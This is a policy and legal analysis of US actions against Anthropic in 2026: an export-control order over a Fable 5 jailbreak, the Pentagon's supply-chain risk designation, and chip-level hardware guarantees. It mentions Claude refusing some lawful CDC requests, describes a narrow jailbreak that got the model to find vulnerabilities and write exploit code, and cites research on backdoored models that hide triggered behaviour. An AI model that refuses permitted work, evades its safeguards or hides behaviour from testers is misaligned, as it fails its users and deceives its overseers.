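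The first of the order's two partial obstacles is the purpose for which it allows early access. A party committee doesn't run a power station or a bank, so it's doubtful that giving it a new model would strengthen critical infrastructure. But "secure innovation" could mean almost anything. A party could also give a credible security reason, since Russian military intelligence broke into the Democratic National Committee's computers in 2016. That reason would apply equally to both parties, but the order doesn't require officials to treat similar applicants alike.

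The second obstacle is the developer, which selects partners jointly with the government and so could refuse to admit one party without the other. It might well refuse, because half its customers would be furious if they found out. But its consent is a weaker safeguard than it appears on paper, because the company would be refusing a favor to the administration reviewing its model, and every extra week of review would cost it money.

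The excluded party would have little recourse under the order, which contains the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights. The party might have a constitutional claim, but it would first have to find out what had happened. The information would probably leak, because a developer's staff and several agencies would know the names, but it might not leak until after the vote. The August framework could contain a fairness rule or a ban on political partners. No one has reported either, and a secret rule would do little to help a party that didn't know about it.

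The favored party's gain would depend on how long its exclusive access lasted. In 12 days, it might use a slightly better model to improve some voter targeting and write some code, while the other party used the best model already on sale. An exclusive period of several months would matter more, and nothing in the order rules one out. The Center's second example is more worrying. In it, the president holds up one company's model while approving a competitor's in which he or his family has invested. The gain would be money rather than a hard-to-measure campaign advantage, and the official would only have to delay a decision.

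Both abuses would be much easier to detect if officials published the selection criteria and, after a short delay, the partners' names. They could do this without revealing anything about the NSA's benchmark. The government would also be unable to punish a company by doing nothing if the rules let a model go on general sale a fixed number of days after the partners received it, unless an official signed a written objection.

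## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two most capable models, the Commerce Department barred the company from letting any foreigner use them without a license. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone that night. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) says the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

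### One model, two releases

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. It released Fable 5 to the public. Less than three months earlier, the company had held that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release of such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

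Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still reach only harmless work. Jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, can be narrow, unlocking one kind of task, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them.

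Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

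### From Amazon's report to the order

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

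The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Reuters' account suggests that officials first contacted the company on June 12, the day of the order, which would have left it little time to respond.

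Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, Anthropic needed an individual license, until further notice, to provide either model to any foreign country or any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including Anthropic employees. It could therefore have kept some researchers from working on the flaw that worried the government.

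### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing rules that apply to every exporter. It can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter that immediately requires the company to get a license for a named item.

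BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from going to China, often before it published a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In August 2022, BIS told Nvidia to get a license before selling A100 and H100 chips to Chinese customers, and it published a rule in October. Another letter, in April 2025, covered the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licenses. Taking a share of the revenue does not keep chips from the Chinese military, so officials had already traded a security restriction for an unrelated benefit.

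The chip letters left Nvidia free to sell the same products in most of the world, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he gave.

One was section 744.22 of the export regulations. BIS introduced these controls in 2021 to carry out the act's instruction to restrict support for foreign military intelligence. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets BIS require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will help military intelligence services from ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Lutnick wrote that there was such a risk, but he gave no facts to support it and applied the restriction to the whole world. The regulation also requires BIS to presume that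 it will refuse a license. Read literally, a hospital in Toronto would have faced a presumed refusal because of what Chinese intelligence might do. Commerce's best defense is that a ban limited to ten countries could be evaded, since a Chinese agent can open an account from Singapore or pose as a Canadian.

Lutnick also cited section 4817 of the act, which concerns emerging technologies. FindLaw's text of that section allows interim controls that begin by "informing a person that a license is required", so it fits an is-informed letter well. But the section covers only technologies that several agencies have first identified through a joint process, which must include public notice and comment.

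S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications but don't have to formally approve an is-informed letter. He may be right about the letter, but that doesn't explain how Commerce could skip the joint process that section 4817 requires.

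Commerce didn't have to give public notice or hold a hearing before it sent the letter, because the U.S. Code exempts its export-control work from the general law that requires them. The exemption also rules out the usual form of judicial review. A court can still consider whether an agency has exceeded its powers, and Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on that ground on June 23. It asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company had dropped the suit by the end of July because access had returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on it.

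### Whether using a model is an export

A judge would have had to decide whether Commerce can treat remote use of a model as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on rented computing power would have counted against the government. Mayer Brown cites a third opinion, from 2011, and reads all three as exempting remote use of software if the provider transfers no technology or source code.

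The government could have replied that rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. The export rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States a finished program without a license, even though a determined person can reconstruct much of the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers, such as attack code, might count as controlled technology. This would justify blocking those answers, but it gives less support for banning every answer.

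Legion's complaint also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which federal sanctions law protects from government controls. According to the Harvard essay, the export regulations lack that protection. But section 4817 bars Commerce from controlling anything the protection covers, so Lutnick's choice of legal basis may have strengthened Legion's argument. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the government's legal theory was at least plausible.

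### Anthropic's reply and the new filter

Anthropic complied but called the order disproportionate. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In more thorough tests that Anthropic had run by June 30, its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of them.

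Outside experts mostly agreed. Anthropic gave the security researcher Katie Moussouris outside research on the bypass. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she found that Fable had first refused to review the code. The researchers then used several manual steps to get it to write scripts for testing repairs. She considered this normal defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

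These comparisons show that the bugs in Amazon's report were easy to find, but not what the same technique could do with harder software, where the model underlying Fable is better than its rivals. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but neither Anthropic nor the government is known to have published a test on harder software.

The company and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add, how many tasks they unlock, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. On the public evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for added ability and probably low for ease of attack, but it is much less clear how many tasks it could unlock.

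Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends the blocked request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more of customers' ordinary programming requests, which makes the product less useful to them.

### The order ends in two stages

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the permission covered foreign employees of both those institutions and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time".

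Four days later, Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models, in a letter that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others reported them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
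- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that Commerce could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic announced its own, more detailed promises on June 30. It would give officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas important to national security, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them. It would also assign staff to joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government work. Some of these promises continued nearly two-year-old testing arrangements, but the company described the scale as new.

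Foreign customers learned from the order that Washington could cut them off overnight. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch". Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate move against Europe, and that it may have reflected either a legitimate security concern or an overreaction. But even a shutdown that wasn't aimed at them gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls have repeatedly driven buyers to foreign alternatives, even inferior ones.

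### The case that officials acted properly

The government was dealing with a model that Anthropic itself considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than almost any human expert. The warning came from Amazon, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate because it would lose money if Anthropic failed. Officials acted after a new discovery, and they say they asked for a voluntary fix first. If the technique had worked on power stations or banks, waiting even a week could have been disastrous.

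A separate concern may explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a way around Fable's safeguards was no reason to restrict a model that never had most of them. Semafor reports that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits a regulation about foreign military intelligence much better than the jailbreak does. It would also explain why American institutions got Mythos back first, while Fable's return had to wait for a better filter.

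Officials then ended the order fairly quickly. InfoQ (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible". None of the reported conditions concerned the military use of Claude, the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic could also accept closer testing without abandoning its principles. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders two days before the order.

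### The case that they were pressuring Anthropic

Anthropic said at the launch that someone would probably find jailbreaks, and the government had tested Fable before its release. CEPA, a think tank, points out that within 24 hours of a company's complaint, officials disabled a model they had already reviewed, using a law meant for foreign adversaries. No developer can promise that its safeguards are unbreakable, as Reddie also argues. If officials can recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, they can recall almost any model, and the important decision is which developer's model to recall.

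Commerce restricted models from Anthropic, a company the administration had already put on a national security blacklist. It did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could find the same bugs, or OpenAI's Daybreak security product, which offered similar abilities. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Hegseth didn't sign the letter, so his remark is weak evidence of Lutnick's motive, but it shows that a senior official saw the order as part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favors some limits on exporting frontier models, also questioned whether security was the real reason.

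Anthropic was in a poor position to resist. If a model is profitable for 120 days, an 18-day shutdown eliminates 15 percent of its profit. The company had also recently filed confidentially to go public, when investors valued it at more than $900 billion. Its promises went well beyond repairing one flaw, because they covered future models and committed computing power to government work. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a phrase that could cover much more than cybersecurity.

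### Weighing the evidence

The order does better on timing and on how it ended than on equal treatment and outside scrutiny. Officials imposed it after the bypass was discovered and lifted it after the repair. But they have never explained publicly why Fable needed an order when models that could do the same work didn't. They could argue that a bypass matters more in a more capable model, which would be a good answer if they had evidence that Amazon's technique could unlock Fable's greater capabilities.

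There is also evidence that officials repurposed the export-control law, even if they acted only for security. Transformer argues that they wanted to remove Fable from the American market too, and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it off for everyone. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. Congress wrote the law to control what reaches foreigners. If that official described the policy correctly, Commerce used the law to recall a model domestically, and Anthropic couldn't have satisfied the government just by fixing its filter.

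Kessler's testimony is more worrying for other developers. He told lawmakers that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path set out in Trump's June executive order. An official who threatens export controls against companies that decline to join a voluntary scheme is using those controls to get cooperation that the president's order doesn't require.

No one has proven that Commerce treated Anthropic worse because of the Pentagon dispute. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick many of the right questions in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical tests supported the order, whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard, and how long Anthropic had been given to fix the problem. Kessler's answers in July,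 as S&P Global reports them, left most of this open. He said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk, and referred lawmakers to CAISI, the department's testing center.

CAISI's assessment is therefore the most important missing document. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." CAISI could have thought that and still considered the remaining danger too great, but outsiders can't tell without at least a published summary. Amazon's full report would help establish how dangerous the technique was. Messages between Commerce, the White House and the Pentagon from the days before June 12 would be better evidence of motive.

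By Sacks's account, Anthropic received its letter only after refusing a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 when officials asked, so its case doesn't show whether a company on better terms with the administration would have received the same letter for refusing. No such company is publicly known to have refused a request.

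## The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic

Three months before the export-control order, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or subvert government systems. Congress created this power to keep foreign spies and other saboteurs from hiding malicious code in military technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used it against an American company that had openly refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI.

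No court ruled on the export-control order, but Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, and the lawsuits made many of the officials' reasons public. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026), which found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

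### The two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

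Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not see officials' prompts, change the model or switch it off.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." In January 2026, Hegseth ordered similar language added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law did not reassure him. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

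### The ultimatum and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. An Anthropic executive described the meeting in a sworn statement, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the government make companies fill orders needed for national defense.

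The two threats make more sense as ways of getting Amodei to sign than as a response to fear of sabotage. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a military can need a supplier it distrusts. But an official who feared that a company would sabotage its software would be unlikely to want to force the company to supply that software.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

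That last order threatened Anthropic's access to computing power. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) discloses that Amazon and Google each own at least 10 percent of the company. Both rent computing power to Anthropic and sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized such a boycott, but Hegseth never withdrew the order.

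The Pentagon completed the paperwork after the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, finished a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

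### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 grew out of a 2010 law and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar conduct by "any person," which makes it easier to apply to a company not regarded as an adversary.

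The 2018 law lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed one case there and another in San Francisco, both on March 9.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
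| First ruling | March 26: judge blocks the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott | April 8: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Later steps | Government's appeal of the March order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

The government has appealed the March order in the San Francisco case. Public reporting does not show whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

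### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech. If speech was a substantial motive for a penalty, officials must prove they would have imposed the same penalty anyway. Lin found direct evidence of motive in Michael's memo, which said Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because it was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this argument because Anthropic had kept similar limits for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and cleared it for secret projects. No document mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

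Lin also ruled that officials had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond. The company saw the reasons for its designation only after it sued. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court detailed evidence that it could not do so, and the government offered none in reply. A hearing could have corrected this basic error. Nine days before Lin's judgment, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, respond before labeling it a Chinese military company.

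The designation also violated section 3252 itself. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its position openly. The law also requires the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain to Congress what alternatives it considered. Hegseth asserted that no such measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

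Finally, Lin found the decision arbitrary, partly because the government's explanation kept changing. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his next declaration, he discussed only the risk that a future update might contain something harmful. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

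The government won on some claims. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. Five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, defeated a claim that they had unlawfully cut ties with Anthropic, because the record didn't show that they had made final decisions. Four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, won on every claim because nothing showed that they had taken part. The judgment also leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

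### The government's case

Anthropic's brief accepts part of the government's argument, that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. Elected leaders and the officers under them decide, within the law, how to fight, and they have good reason to refuse a supplier that wants a say in those decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Few commanders would accept that arrangement during a battle.

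Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the penalties began, Amodei told officials that the company had no objection to that use.

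These are reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

The argument about inspection is harder to answer, and it does not depend on Anthropic's statements to the press. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so a model's built-in caution can unintentionally obstruct lawful government work. Anthropic fixed that problem, but testing can miss behavior that someone has deliberately hidden. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behavior. A company with strong moral objections to certain uses might have more reason than its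 rivals to hide such behavior in its models.

The concern about sabotage still fits the facts badly. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before installing it, controls when to replace it, and reported no sign of tampering. A company planning sabotage would also do better to sign the contract without objecting. Under Hegseth's terms, Anthropic could have avoided the designation on February 27 by accepting "all lawful uses," but that would not have made its models easier to inspect.

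### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals judges refused an emergency request to suspend the section 4713 designation. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war with Iran, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly, but from April on the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic under section 4713, while Lin's order protected the company's other business.

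At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao as calling the technology "a fundamental black box." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, sharply criticized the designation.

The same judges split the same way on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. The majority also found no constitutional violation. The law normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond, but the court accepted that Hegseth could act immediately on urgent national security grounds. Press Rundown's *U.S.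 appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the ruling allows restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. The ruling does not revive the boycott of Anthropic's other business.

The two courts' results are partly compatible, because the statutes differ and Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott that nobody defended. Their accounts of the dispute are harder to reconcile. The appeals court's April order described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin thought that officials were punishing the company for criticizing them in public. The difference matters a great deal to the First Amendment claim but less to whether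 officials repurposed the power. On either account, they used a law against sabotage to deal with a supplier that would not accept their terms, which section 4713 allows if the September ruling stands.

In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The technology trade group CCIA also objects, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, as had more than a dozen other groups and individuals, including Alan Rozenshtein and Dean Ball. Rozenshtein and Ball later criticized the administration's handling of Fable and GPT-5.6, but they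 were not neutral observers of those disputes because they had supported Anthropic. The docket lists one outside brief for the Pentagon, from Thayer.

As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

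### Motive, speed and the missing controls

The record of the designation is much stronger evidence of repurposing than anything public about the export-control order. Officials tied the penalty to the company's conduct toward them, conceded that its technology was no riskier than its rivals', and kept seeking its help. In April, news reports said the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence, because replacing even dangerous software takes time.

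Much of the proof exists because officials expressed their anger on social media and repeated some of it in a memo. A more careful official could have said nothing in public and written a four-page memo about hidden flaws in AI models. Two of the three appeals judges sided with the Pentagon even though they had the posts and the memo as evidence. A company would probably have a weaker case if officials kept their anger private.

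Lin blocked the penalties 27 days after they began and 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for litigation. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner had replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the penalties stood, but it could keep serving its other customers while it waited for the ruling.

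An order to stop renewing chip licenses would have left Anthropic less time. If expiry dates were evenly staggered, 17 days without renewals would idle about 19 percent of a developer's chips under 90-day licenses, 57 percent under 30-day licenses and all of them under 7-day licenses. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse emergency relief and more than six months to decide the case. The Pentagon's original 180-day deadline for removing Claude expired on September 1, over three weeks before that decision.

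The dispute did not involve a compute registry, chip control or model license. The case is therefore good evidence that officials will redirect a security power against a domestic AI company, but not of how they would use powers they did not have. Hegseth's boycott did not cut off Anthropic's computing power. Government lawyers could not name a law that allowed the boycott. A chip-licensing statute might allow it, depending on whether Congress let officials refuse renewals company by company.

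## Technical designs that limit what an authority can do to one user

Congress could forbid officials to refuse chip licenses company by company, and engineers could go further by building chips that make such a refusal impossible, or at least hard to hide. The fullest attempt is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a security system for AI chips set out in three April 2025 reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The system is meant to let rival states check each other's AI work, but much of it also applies to a dispute between a company and its own government.

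### Rules and discretion

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rules that apply to every chip from discretionary power over a particular chip. A rule might block any training run above 10²⁷ operations unless the model passes a safety test. An authority that sets this rule restricts its friends as well as its critics. An operating license is discretionary, because the authority can stop renewing one company's licenses while it renews everyone else's.

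A rule can still target one state or company. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a voting majority of states could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses. An official could similarly target a company by setting a size limit that only its next model would exceed. But everyone could read that rule, and it would also restrict any rival that caught up.

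Some legitimate controls need discretion rather than rules, because a chip can register what it computes but not why. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software vulnerabilities, which looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Someone has to judge the user's intent. Rules work better for limits that everyone can accept, such as a cap on the size of training runs. The designs that best protect a lawful company therefore tend to be the least useful against a terrorist.

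### The processor and its enclosure

In the FlexHEG design, an AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a smaller guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt them, and sign statements about what the AI chip had done. If someone opened the enclosure, sensors would erase the secret keys and might also burn out fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The designers would keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

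The same hardware could give an authority little power or a great deal. In the mildest setting, the chip only produces proofs that its owner can choose to share. In a stricter one, it blocks computations that break a set of rules, and the power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must agree. The chip could also require an operating license. It might stop working unless its owner installed a signed update about every three months, to keep the rules current.

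Petrie and colleagues argue that chips configured only to produce proofs would give states no new coercive power. That is true of the chip itself, which would keep running if a developer refused to share a proof, but officials could still respond by issuing an export order or canceling a contract.

David Dalrymple, who devised the concept, originally wanted a stronger version in which chips would enforce agreed rules without sending anything back to an authority, and the authority would not know who owned them. The chips would also reject any future rule that required reporting. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably couldn't do this, because some rules depend on information that a chip doesn't have and inspectors need a list of owners and locations. Nobody yet knows how to define a backdoor precisely enough for a chip to recognize one in an update.

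### A minimum that nobody can switch off

A baseline ruleset is a set of computations that a chip will always perform, even after its license or other rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. One version would let the owner of a small cluster run anything, as long as the cluster's outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger cluster. The limit on cluster size would roughly match the computing power that criminals can get anyway. Withholding a license would then do little harm to a university laboratory, but a frontier developer would still lose nearly everything, because it needs tens of thousands of chips working together.

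A frontier developer would gain more if authorities could permanently approve particular workloads, such as answering questions with a named model and its safeguards. A company whose licenses lapsed could then keep selling its approved models while it went to court. Anthropic waited 17 days after suing for its first ruling against the Pentagon, and a company could survive a much longer wait if its products kept working. But approving a workload is a discretionary decision, so an official could delay a critic's model while approving a rival's. Permanent approval is also dangerous when a flaw turns up later, as one did in Fable 5 within three days of its release.

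How well a guaranteed baseline protects users depends heavily on how much performance it allows. In RAND's offline licensing scheme, as Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired license keeps 1 percent of its performance, so a developer with 100,000 chips would be left with the equivalent of 1,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that a generous baseline would weaken the control and a very low one would be almost the same as having none. They also point out that if the baseline cannot be revoked, the authority could not close a loophole in it without the owners' cooperation, even if smugglers found a way to combine many small clusters into a supercomputer.

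### Location servers that cannot single out a chip

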